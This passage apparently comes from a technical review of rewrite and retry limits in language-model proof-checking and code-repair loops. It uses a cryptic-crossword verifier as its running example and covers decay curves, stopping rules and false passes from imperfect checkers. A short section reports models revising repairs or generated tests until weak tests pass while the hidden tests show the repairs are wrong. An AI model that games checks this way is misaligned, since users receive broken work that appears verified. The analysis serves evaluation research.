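The last column gives the completion rate after two repairs as a share of the rate after ten. It is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the average gains together. A limit of two repairs would lose few completed tasks in five of the set-ups, but in the plain chat loop it would lose more than a quarter of the tasks that ten repairs complete. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain.

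The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show why a large gain from the first repair can be misleading. In one version, the original prompt includes the tests. In the other, the model gets information about them only from error messages, so the first repair is its first attempt with the full requirements. Including that information from the start would have made most of those repairs unnecessary.

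The tool affected the shape of the curve more than the model did. With LDB, Qwen completed about 30% of tasks on its first draft and Gemma about 85%, yet both curves flattened after roughly the same number of repairs. This suggests measuring the useful number of repairs for each system instead of copying a limit from another one.

Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, so the tiny gains from later repairs may be noise. They also point out that stronger models may need fewer repairs.

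### Fitting a decay curve

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to predict when further attempts stop being useful. They tested 18 models on HumanEval and fitted an exponential curve to the contribution of each attempt:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the share of problems that the first draft solves, t is the number of debugging attempts since then, and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness falls by half after ln 2 / λ attempts, which is the half-life, and by 80% after ln 5 / λ attempts. Adnan and Kuhn round the results up to whole numbers.

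For gpt-3.5-turbo, λ was 1.33, so each attempt was about 26% as effective as the one before. Its effectiveness fell by half within one attempt and by 80% within two. Codestral's λ was 0.34, so each attempt was about 71% as effective as the one before. Its effectiveness took three attempts to fall by half and five to fall by 80%.

The curve fitted 13 models very well by Adnan and Kuhn's standard, an R² of at least 0.9. R² measures the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. One fit was good and three were poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of the problems with its first draft and the rest almost at once, which left too few points to fit a curve.

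Each fit used at most six points, and Adnan and Kuhn left out attempts that solved nothing. A high R² on so few points is only weak evidence that the decline is exponential, and it doesn't explain why the decline happens.

### A constant chance of success

The simplest model has no decline at all. Suppose that every attempt at a proof passes with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before. The chance that all *k* + 1 attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^(*k*+1), so the chance of a pass under a limit of *k* rewrites is

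1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*+1)

| Chance per attempt | No rewrites | Limit of 2 | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.0% | 93.6% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 88.2% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 46.9% | 68.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 19.9% |

Without a limit, the average number of attempts, *E*, follows from a short argument. The first attempt always happens. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the process is back where it started:

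*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*

This model gives no reason to set a limit. If a pass is worth *V* and an attempt uses resources worth *c*, another attempt is worthwhile whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. Since *p* is fixed in this model, the comparison comes out the same after fifty failures as after one, and a designer who believed the model would either make no attempt or keep trying until one passed. Limits make sense because the chance of success differs between cases or changes over time, and nobody knows it in advance.

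*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the constant-chance model to program verification. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and getting a solver to prove the result. Every attempt at any stage succeeds with the same probability, δ, and each stage repeats until it succeeds. Each stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, or eight attempts if δ is 0.5.

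Under the assumptions Dantas and colleagues make, 4/δ is the average number of attempts, although they present it as a ceiling for planning. Many runs take longer. With δ at 0.5, the average is eight, and stopping there would leave 36% of runs unfinished. They report that 99% of simulated runs finished within 17 attempts at that setting. With δ at 0.1, the average is 40, and 99% finished within 97.

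The paper also gives a formula for setting timeouts, which bounds the chance of needing more than *k* attempts at α(1 − δ)^*k*, where α is a constant that depends on δ. This bound is too optimistic. With δ at 0.5, it puts the chance of needing more than 17 attempts below 0.01%, but the true chance under the model is 0.64%, the probability of getting at most three successes in 17 tries. Calculating that probability directly is safer than using the formula.

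Real stages are also unlikely to share one value of δ. The success rates Dantas and colleagues collect from earlier work range from 36% for one model's loop invariants to 88% for another system's hardware assertions. If two stages succeed 90% of the time and two succeed 30% of the time, the formula predicts 6.7 attempts based on the average success rate of 60%. The actual average would be 8.9, because the difficult stages take up most of the attempts. The model also assumes that a completed stage stays completed, but a formaliser that returns a whole new program can break a line that had already passed.

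Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials matched the theory closely, but these were simulations that didn't use a language model. For each of nine values of δ, a program drew 10,000 sets of four random numbers from the distribution that the theory assumes and summed each set. The sums averaged close to 4/δ because that is the expected sum of four draws from that distribution. The trials therefore can't show that δ stays constant in a real loop, and the paper leaves tests with real models to future work.

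### Why the pass rate can fall when no case changes

The constant-chance model could still hold for individual cases even though success rates fall in real systems. Suppose a system has 1,000 explanations to formalise. Half are easy and have a 0.6 chance of passing on every attempt. The other half are hard and have a 0.02 chance. The table shows the expected numbers, rounded to whole explanations.

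| Attempt | Easy cases still open | Hard cases still open | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 310 | 31% |
| 2 | 200 | 490 | 130 | 19% |
| 3 | 80 | 480 | 58 | 10% |
| 4 | 32 | 471 | 29 | 6% |
| 5 | 13 | 461 | 17 | 4% |
| 6 | 5 | 452 | 12 | 3% |

By the third attempt, the pass rate has dropped by two-thirds. This is a selection effect, since the easy cases pass early and the hard ones make up a growing share of those that remain. No case has become harder, and the model has not got worse at rewriting.

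Exponential curves fit both the passes and the pass rates in this example with an R² above 0.99, which is excellent by Adnan and Kuhn's standard, even though no ability decays in the example. Their curves, and those of Kiecker and colleagues, might therefore reflect a mix of easy and hard problems as much as any loss of ability.

If later rewrites pass less often because the remaining cases are hard, the system should stop or find a stronger model. If the conversation is the problem, perhaps because the model keeps returning to a bad idea, clearing the conversation could help. To tell which cause applies, a designer could save the conversation after the first, third and fifth failures on the same explanation and generate 20 independent rewrites from each point. If the share that passes falls from one point to the next, the chance of success is declining for that explanation. If the share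 stays level, the overall decline comes from easier cases passing early and leaving the harder ones.

### Restarting from a clean context

In a related experiment, Adnan and Kuhn gave nine models six attempts per problem, counting the first draft. In one condition, the model kept revising in the same conversation. In the other two, the system erased the conversation once the fitted curve predicted a loss of 50% or 80%, and the model started again with only the original problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

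| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
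| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

Restarting at a 50% loss added four percentage points on average, and restarting at an 80% loss added 3.5. Of the 18 results with a restart, 16 were better than the baseline and two were slightly worse. Restarts didn't require more text. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 averaged about 89,000 tokens with restarts and about 108,000 without.

These gains suggest that selection isn't the full explanation. If each problem had one fixed chance of success, the same for a revision as for a fresh draft, erasing the conversation would make no difference, but it helped several of these models substantially. Revisions may be less likely to succeed than fresh drafts from the first revision on, rather than getting worse with each one. Either way, a fresh draft would be the better use of a late attempt.

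The experiment doesn't show that the timing calculated from the curve matters, because Adnan and Kuhn didn't compare it with restarting at an arbitrary point. They also took the decay rates from the same benchmark they used to test the restarts. The models are small and fairly old, and those that already solved more than 90% of the problems gained least.

In a crossword system, a restart could mean translating the same explanation again without giving the formaliser its failed proof, or moving on to another of the ten explanations for that candidate. Moving on helps when the explanation itself is wrong, because a new translation shouldn't be able to fix that.

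Chatterjee found a similar pattern when deciding how long to let a model think. Darmok normally stops Gemini after 90 seconds on a clue. Chatterjee reran 200 calls that had hit this limit, allowing 180 seconds. Of these, 48 finished in under 90 seconds, so a retry under the original limit would have been enough. Of the 55 answers that took between 90 and 180 seconds, only 21 were right, although the model's median confidence in them was 99 out of 100. Of the answers that arrived within 90 seconds, 98.6% were right. Selection probably explains part of the difference here too, since harder clues tend to take longer.

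Retries work much better when there is new information to use. Of 71 test clues that Darmok failed to solve without any crossing letters, it solved 63 once other answers had supplied some. Darmok therefore skips some later retries if a clue's pattern of known letters hasn't changed since the last completed attempt. A proof checker could similarly stop early if a rewrite fails in exactly the same way as the previous version, since the formaliser would otherwise receive the same messages again.

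### Choosing the number

For the mixture of easy and hard explanations, a limit of two results in 2,250 calls and 497 passes, or about 4.5 calls per pass. Raising the limit to five adds 1,434 calls but only 58 passes, or about 25 calls per extra pass. If the system used those 1,434 calls on new explanations from the same mixture, with a limit of two, it would get about 317 passes.

This choice applies to the crossword system because it can generate more explanations as well as more rewrites. The calculation somewhat overstates the value of new explanations, since ten explanations for one clue often resemble each other and a second proof of an answer adds less than the first. A low rewrite limit with many explanations is still a sensible starting point when explanations take little compute to generate. A higher limit makes more sense when they take a lot and the formaliser mostly makes small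 mistakes in translating them.

A designer can choose the number from a trial on clues with known answers:

1. Set a generous limit, such as ten, and record the attempt on which each proof passes.
2. Count passes for right answers separately from passes for wrong ones.
3. For each possible limit, work out how many right answers gain their first proof and how many calls that takes.
4. Stop where the next rewrite costs more than it is worth, or where a new explanation would do better.

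The trial has to be repeated whenever the prompt, the hints or the model changes, since each can move the point where the curve flattens. Kiecker and colleagues recommend that researchers report and justify the limit used in an experiment, because systems with different limits are hard to compare.

The limit can change a reported average. In their 2024 comparison of answers, Andrews and Witteveen counted a proof that never passed as if it had taken six rewrites, one more than the limit. If one explanation passes on its first draft and another never passes, the average is three rewrites. With a limit of two, the same convention would give an average of 1.5 for the same two explanations. It is clearer to report the share that passed within the limit and the average number of rewrites for those that did.

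### What to do when the limit is reached

A system that runs out of rewrites can report failure, return its best guess, start again or continue with a warning. DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models, once offered two of these as separate commands. Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, introduced `Assert` for essential conditions and `Suggest` for desirable ones. Both take a condition and an error message. They behave identically until the number of retries, *r*, reaches the maximum, *R*:

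| Result of the check | `Assert` | `Suggest` |
|---|---|---|
| condition true | continue and reset *r* to 0 | continue and reset *r* to 0 |
| condition false, *r* below *R* | retry with the failed output and the message, and add 1 to *r* | the same |
| condition false, *r* equal to *R* | stop with an error | log a warning, reset *r* to 0 and continue |

The default maximum was two retries, the same as Andrews and Witteveen's limit in 2025. In one of Singhvi and colleagues' examples, a program writes search queries to help answer a question. Two suggestions check that each query is under 100 characters and different from earlier ones. `Suggest` fits here because a 110-character query may still find the right page. Retrying could be very effective for simple conditions like these. In a quiz-writing task, it raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 37.6% to 98.8%.

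The DSPy documentation now describes Assertions as deprecated and unsupported, and directs users to the `dspy.Refine` module. It also mentions `dspy.Suggest` as an alternative, although the same page presents `Suggest` as part of the deprecated feature. New code shouldn't depend on `Assert` or `Suggest`, but the distinction between them is easy to program into any loop.

Most assertions in an executable proof should behave like `Assert`. If the program continues after RUD and ASS fail to spell RUDE, its final result no longer shows whether the wordplay works. A warning could be enough for a minor irregularity, such as a joining word in the clue that no step accounts for.

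When Andrews and Witteveen's system has no proof for any candidate, it returns the most frequent one. Chatterjee examined how much this fallback contributes, using results for 200 validation clues recorded in the project's evaluation script. Choosing the candidate with the most proofs, with no fallback, solved 28 clues (14%). Choosing the most frequent candidate and ignoring the proofs solved 56 (28%), as did the combined system. Half of the combined system's right answers therefore came from the fallback, and the proofs did not raise the overall score on these clues. On the test clues, the combined system beat frequency alone by seven percentage points.

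Whether to use a fallback depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In the *Times* championship, a blank square and a wrong letter count equally against the solver, so a guess can't lower the score. As a last resort, Darmok fills a gap with a dictionary word that fits the known letters. It did this for four clues during its final 43 days of daily puzzles, and three of the guesses were right.

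In other settings a wrong answer is worse than none. If a fallback is right 28% of the time, it is worth using only when the loss from a wrong answer is less than about 0.39 times the gain from a right one. The loss from a faulty software repair could easily exceed that limit, in which case it would be better to report failure. The failure report should include the last set of failed assertions, so that a person can decide whether to correct the proof or abandon the answer.

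## Why more rewrites make a pass weaker evidence

Raising the rewrite limit lets more answers pass, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence that the answer is right, even with the same checker. Most right answers pass within a few attempts, while the chance that a wrong answer has passed keeps growing with each further attempt.

### One answer, several attempts

Suppose a proof of a right answer passes each attempt with probability *t*, and a proof of a wrong answer passes with a smaller probability *f*. The answer stays fixed, and the system stops at the first pass. If the attempts are independent, the constant-chance formula gives these probabilities of a pass within *n* attempts:

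1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ for a right answer, and

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ for a wrong one.

A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the ratio of these two chances. With one attempt, the ratio is *t*/*f*. As *n* grows, both chances approach 1, so the ratio falls towards 1, where a pass would leave the odds unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that *t* is 0.4, *f* is 0.05, and 20% of candidates are right. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates, 200 right and 800 wrong.

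| Attempts allowed | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Ratio | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 8.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 128 | 78 | 6.6 | 62% |
| 3 | 157 | 114 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 6 | 191 | 212 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 11 | 199 | 345 | 2.3 | 37% |

With these rates, if the limit were raised from two rewrites to five, 34 more right answers and 98 more wrong ones would pass. Andrews and Witteveen have used both limits. With no limit, every candidate would eventually pass, and the share of right answers would return to 20%.

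The table treats all passes under a given limit alike, but it also matters when a pass arrived. For a pass on exactly the *n*th attempt, the ratio is

(*t*/*f*) × ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*))ⁿ⁻¹

For the first six attempts, this gives 8.0, 5.1, 3.2, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.8. An answer that first passes on the sixth attempt has a 17% chance of being right, which is lower than before anyone tested it, because the five failures outweigh the pass. A system should therefore report the attempt number along with the proof. Under this model, a pass on the first draft is equally strong evidence whether the limit was two or ten.

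### When attempts are not independent

Hints are meant to change the chance of success on the next attempt, so they break the independence assumption and can make a pass either stronger or weaker evidence. Suppose a hint corrects slips such as "an artist" and raises *t* to 0.6 on the second attempt without helping wrong answers. Of the answers that pass within two attempts, 66% are right, compared with 62% in the table. If the hint instead lists claims that would pass, as in the ERNE trace, it might raise *f* to 0.15 without changing *t*, which would lower the share to 45%.

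Attempts can also resemble each other without any hints. Suppose 5% of wrong answers pass every time and the other 95% never do. The average *f* is still 0.05, but rewriting gives wrong answers no new chances, and after six attempts 83% of passes are right. If instead 40% of right answers always pass and the rest never do, while wrong answers have an independent 5% chance of passing on each attempt, only 27% of passes are right after six attempts. So first-draft pass rates alone aren't enough to work out the effect of the limit.

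In practice, some rewrites repeat earlier versions. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash translate informal arguments into formal ones and revise them when a prover or a language-model judge found a fault. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences with explanations, 99.1% of first rewrites differed from every earlier version, but only 39.2% of second rewrites did.

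A proof should get the same verdict each time it is submitted. If a language model decides some of the checks, the verdict might change, and a wrong proof could pass just because the formaliser resubmitted it. The checker can prevent this by storing its verdict on each claim and reusing it.

Repeated judging can make a check stronger if every verdict must be favourable. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true synonym claims and 10% of false ones, with independent errors. Accepting a claim when any of three verdicts is "yes" lets through 27% of false claims. Requiring all three to be "yes" lets through 0.1% of false claims and still accepts 73% of true ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies both rules to written reasoning, with three verification attempts each. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*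 (2026) also distinguishes repeating a check on one candidate, which can make the verdict more reliable, from sampling new candidates, which is a form of search. A rewrite loop samples new candidates and accepts any that passes.

Judges tend to share mistakes, though, so the real gain from repeated judging is smaller. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses data in which eight language-model judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges.

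### A stopping rule

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on what a right acceptance is worth and what a false one costs. Call these *V* and *C*, and let *p* be the share of candidates that are right at the start. For a candidate to gain its first pass on attempt *n*, it must fail *n* − 1 times and then pass. Ignoring the cost of computation, attempt *n* is worth making if

*p*(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻¹*tV* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹*fC*

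The left side is the expected gain from right answers, and the right side is the expected loss from wrong ones. The left side shrinks faster as *n* grows, so once an attempt isn't worth making, no later one is either. Solving for *n* gives

*n* < 1 + ln[*ptV* / ((1 − *p*)*fC*)] / ln[(1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*)]

With equal stakes and the rates above, this is 1 + ln 2 / ln 1.58, or about 2.5, so two attempts (one rewrite) are best. In the table, too, the margin of right acceptances over false ones is largest after two attempts, at 50, compared with 40 after one and 43 after three. After six attempts, false acceptances exceed right ones by 21.

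How many attempts to allow depends on how the harm of a false acceptance compares with the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, up to seven attempts are worthwhile. If it is three times the benefit, even a pass on the first draft isn't enough to justify accepting the answer.

The right number of attempts also depends on how plausible the candidate was to begin with. Under equal stakes, a candidate with a 50% chance of being right should get five attempts, and one with a 5% chance should get none. A crossword system can roughly estimate this chance from how many of its 20 guesses produced each candidate. Giving more rewrites to the frequent candidates would probably work better than a single limit for all of them, though a correct candidate that was rarely guessed would then need a very good first draft.

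Accounting for computation lowers the number further. The designer adds the cost of a call, multiplied by the chance that the candidate is still open, to the right side of the first inequality.

### Many candidates at once

The stopping rule treats each candidate separately, but a search gives an error many places to occur. Suppose 19 of 20 distinct candidates are wrong. With ten explanations for each and three attempts per explanation, the checker may examine

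19 × 10 × 3 = 570

proofs of wrong answers for a single clue. Even if each has only a one in a thousand chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁷⁰, or about 43%.

| Rewrite limit | Checks on wrong answers | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 17% |
| 2 | 570 | 43% |
| 5 | 1,140 | 68% |

Reducing the chance to 5% with a limit of two would require a checker that accepts at most about one wrong proof in 11,000. This again assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 30 attempts for a candidate passed or failed together, the chance would be only 1.9%, so the chance for a real system is probably between 1.9% and 43%. The 20 guesses also usually include duplicates, which reduces the number of checks.

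New explanations add to this count just as rewrites do, so spending calls on them instead doesn't avoid the problem of false passes.

A false pass does the most harm when the right answer isn't on the list, a problem that Andrews and Witteveen say limits their system's accuracy. Every pass is then false, so the best possible result is that nothing passes. If the right answer is on the list, it may pass too, and the system then has to choose between two "proved" answers. A false pass can also displace a good guess, as may have happened with the "Quick" clues.

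Counting the explanations that pass could help in choosing between answers. If four of the ten explanations for one answer pass and only one passes for another, the first answer has better support, unless all four depend on the same doubtful synonym.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, established a more general result about systems that keep generating solutions until one passes. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, and used much larger hidden test suites to check whether the programs were actually correct. They gathered at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

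Some accepted programs had errors that the original tests could not detect. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded each number down to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single untested attempt by GPT-4o. No amount of resampling would let those models match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, because resampling only produces more passing programs of the same quality.

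Stroebl and colleagues then looked for the best number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that was accepted lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. Although computation did not count against the score, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison when the penalty for a false acceptance was 4 points. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. But for some weaker models, errors built up slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

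### Why fresh answers behave differently

This result resembles the one for rewrites, but the mechanism is different. In resampling, each attempt can produce a new answer to the task. Suppose every new answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the checker again accepts 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- a right answer passes, with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08;
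- a wrong answer passes, with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04;
- nothing passes, and the system draws again under the same conditions.

A pass is twice as likely to be right as wrong, whichever attempt produces it, so the share of right passes is 67% after one attempt, six or a thousand. More attempts only raise the chance of getting a pass at all. Iyengar proves this as part of an exact formula for success, and Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same constant share from Bayes' rule.

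A rewrite keeps the same answer, so each failure is evidence against that answer. In the earlier example, a candidate starts with a 20% chance of being right, which drops to 14% after one failure and 2% after five. A system that draws a new answer after each failure starts again at 20%.

Accuracy still fell with more attempts in the programming experiments, because the tasks differed in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. On easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of its programs are correct. On the remaining hard tasks, only 13% are. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following shares of correct programs among those accepted on each attempt:

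| Attempt | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 37% | 84% |
| 2 | 96% | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 96% | 37% | 42% |
| 4 | 96% | 37% | 38% |

Neither kind of task changes from one attempt to the next, but almost all the later passes come from hard tasks. With equal stakes, two attempts are best here too.

The difference between easy and hard tasks follows from a formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). If a model is right with probability *α* and the checker accepts every right solution and a share *ε* of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted solution is wrong is

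(1 − *α*)*ε* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*ε*)

This rises as *α* falls. The same check is therefore less reliable on a problem the model finds hard.

Problems often seem to differ widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

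Both effects occur in a crossword system. It rewrites the proof but keeps the answer fixed, so each failure is evidence against that answer. Its clues also vary widely in difficulty, so passes that come after many rewrites tend to be for hard clues.

### Later tests

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied a loop closer to proof rewriting. A model repaired real software in response to a bug report, and a generated test checked the repair. If the test failed, the model could revise the repair or the test for up to 15 rounds. Hidden tests then showed whether the repair was correct.

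| Model | Passed at first | Of these, wrong | Passed after rewriting | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |

Most of the passes that came from rewriting were false. For Claude, rewriting appeared to produce eight successes, but the net gain was five, because one of the original repairs was already correct and rewriting broke two others.

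In one case, the bug report was about displaying data as JSON. The generated test had one simple example. The revised code handled that example but returned an empty value for data that couldn't be written as JSON, a case that a hidden test covered.

Even when Claude couldn't see the generated test and was told only whether its repair had passed, 13 of its 18 late passes were wrong. When Ahmed and colleagues also removed the other diagnostic information, 8 of 14 were wrong. These numbers are too small to rank the three versions, but they suggest that copying from feedback isn't the only problem. Harder bugs were also more likely to reach the rewriting stage, so the table can't separate the effect of rewriting from that of difficulty.

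False acceptances need to be measured even for stronger models. Iyengar calculated how often a model's wrong HumanEval programs pass the original tests, using mostly programs released by Stroebl and colleagues. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the finding that weak models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because one rate is a share of wrong programs and the other is a share of accepted programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model makes fewer errors, but they are harder to catch. Upgrading the formaliser could therefore raise *f* as well as *t*, which would change the best rewrite limit.

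The evidence from 2026 models is more favourable to rewriting. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics statements, Xu and colleagues found that as the prover accepted more of the outputs, the outputs also became more faithful to the original. On e-SNLI, however, the third rewrite made some correct versions incorrect and repaired none, so the share of faithful outputs fell from 64% to 63%.

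### When a low limit does harm

The main objection to a low limit is that it rejects right answers because of trivial mistakes, such as a missing bracket, that are no evidence against an answer like CAMERA. In the first example, allowing one attempt rejects 60% of the right answers, and allowing three rejects 22%.

Rejecting a sound draft can also lead to a worse one. In a hand-checked sample of e-SNLI problems, Xu and colleagues found that at least one check wrongly rejected a correct first draft for 24% of the problems. Rewriting corrected a wrong draft for 16% of the problems and made a correct one wrong for 8%. Their analysis shows that a correct first draft can end up incorrect only if a check wrongly rejects it, because the loop would otherwise stop.

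The best response is to count unreadable drafts separately from failed proofs. Suppose the checker can't read half of all drafts, and this happens equally often for right and wrong answers. If *t* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.05, then 80% of readable proofs of right answers pass, and 10% of readable proofs of wrong answers do. If the system retries until it has a readable proof and judges that proof once, 160 of the 200 right answers pass and 80 of the 800 wrong ones do. A pass is still right 67% of the time, as with a single ordinary attempt, but twice as many right answers get through. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the net gain is 80, compared with 50 for the best limit on the number of ordinary attempts.

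Errors of form can be very common, as they were in Chatterjee's test of the crossword checker. Retries that fix them can be counted separately only if they don't change the claims. If the formaliser fixes a bracket and also changes a synonym, the new version should count as another attempt at the proof.

A checker that never accepts a wrong answer (*f* = 0) doesn't have this problem. Every pass is right however late it comes, and the only reason to limit rewrites is the compute they use. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), where a tool could check every result, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of software issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Without such a tool, most of the benefit disappeared. On MATH problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which methods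 such as majority voting selected a right answer rose by less than one percentage point, to 41.4%.

Software tests are imperfect checkers, so the 56% may include some false passes. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis in which wrong repairs that passed the tests inflated reported success rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

Lean comes much closer, at least when the theorem's statement is fixed and correct. Even then, the computation required is a good reason to stop retrying. In *VERITAS* (2026), a system that searches for Lean proofs, GPT-6 Luna solved 199 theorems, and retrying 12 that had run out of time added three more. Of 95 theorems that went to a second phase of the search, 49 were solved in all three runs of the experiment and 35 in none. Another run of the same system would probably use more computation without proving most of those 35.

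## Measuring whether the checker tells right answers from wrong ones

How strongly a pass suggests that an answer is right depends on how often right and wrong answers pass. Measuring those rates requires clues with known answers. *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct* reports such a test on 100 clues. For each clue, Andrews and Witteveen gave their system the right answer and a near miss, which is a wrong answer chosen to resemble the right one. They then compared how easily the system proved each.

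### The paired test

The procedure has four steps:

1. A small language model, Llama 3 (8B), reads the clue and its true answer and marks the words it takes to be the definition. Andrews and Witteveen had trained it on 5,371 annotated clues.
2. A program searches a list of crossword words for those that fit the answer's length. The near-miss is the one closest in meaning to the marked definition, according to FastText.
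3. Llama writes five explanations for each of the two answers.
4. Gemini turns each explanation into an executable proof, with up to five rewrites.

Over 100 clues, this makes 1,000 explanations and at most 6,000 attempts at a proof. Andrews and Witteveen compared the two answers in each pair on three scores: the number of proofs completed, the fewest rewrites that any completed proof needed, and the mean number of rewrites, with a failure counted as six. The scores can disagree, as in this invented pair:

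| | True answer | Near-miss | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites for each explanation | 1, 2, fail, fail, fail | 0, fail, fail, fail, fail | |
| Proofs completed | 2 | 1 | true answer |
| Fewest rewrites | 1 | 0 | near-miss |
| Mean rewrites | 4.2 | 4.8 | true answer |

They ran the test with two versions of Gemini:

| Formaliser | Score | True answer wins | Draw | Near-miss wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
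| Gemini 1.0 Pro | proofs completed | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| | fewest rewrites | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| | mean rewrites | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | proofs completed | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| | fewest rewrites | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| | mean rewrites | 42% | 53% | 5% |

In the first row, the true answer won 38 of the 41 pairs that had a winner, or 93%. If the system had no preference, the true answer would do that well only about once in 190 million tests. So the proofs contain information about which answer is right, though Andrews and Witteveen describe the system as far from a reliable judge of correctness.

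### What the draws hide

A draw on completed proofs can mean that the system proved neither answer or that it proved both equally often. Those are very different results. Suppose that in every decided pair only the winner had a proof. The first row of results would then fit either of these two systems:

| In the drawn pairs | True answers with a proof | Near-misses with a proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
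| neither answer has a proof | 38 | 3 | 12.7 |
| both answers have a proof | 97 | 62 | 1.6 |

The published figures don't include the shares of correct answers and near-misses that had a proof. Without them, we can't tell whether the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer but misses most of the right ones, or accepts nearly everything, in which case a pass would mean little.

Two answers without any proof tie on all three scores, but two answers with the same number of proofs will often have needed different numbers of rewrites, in which case the mean separates them. Switching from completed proofs to mean rewrites reduced the draws only from 59 to 56 with one model and from 55 to 53 with the other. This suggests that the system probably proved neither answer in most draws, unless nearly all the passes came on the first draft. If it proved neither answer in most draws, it failed to prove the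 right answer for more than half of the clues.

The test also compares only two answers, while a crossword system may have to choose among 20. Andrews and Witteveen warn that wrong answers would start to dominate in a longer list. If each wrong answer independently had a 3% chance of having more proofs than the right one, at least one of 19 wrong answers would do so for 44% of clues. The 3% rate is itself uncertain because it rests on three cases in 100 pairs. Those results are consistent with rates from 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put the share of clues affected between 11% and 82%. For any given rate, the true share is probably lower than this calculation gives, because wrong answers are likely to beat the right one on the same few clues, where the right answer has no proof.

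### Two kinds of near-miss

The result also depends on how hard the near-misses are to tell from the right answers. In the clue "rudeness about son's computer language (4)", the right answer is LISP and the near-miss is RUDE. RUDE resembles "rudeness", which is part of the wordplay, but has nothing to do with the definition, "computer language". Llama presumably marked the wrong words as the definition, and the search then found a word to match them.

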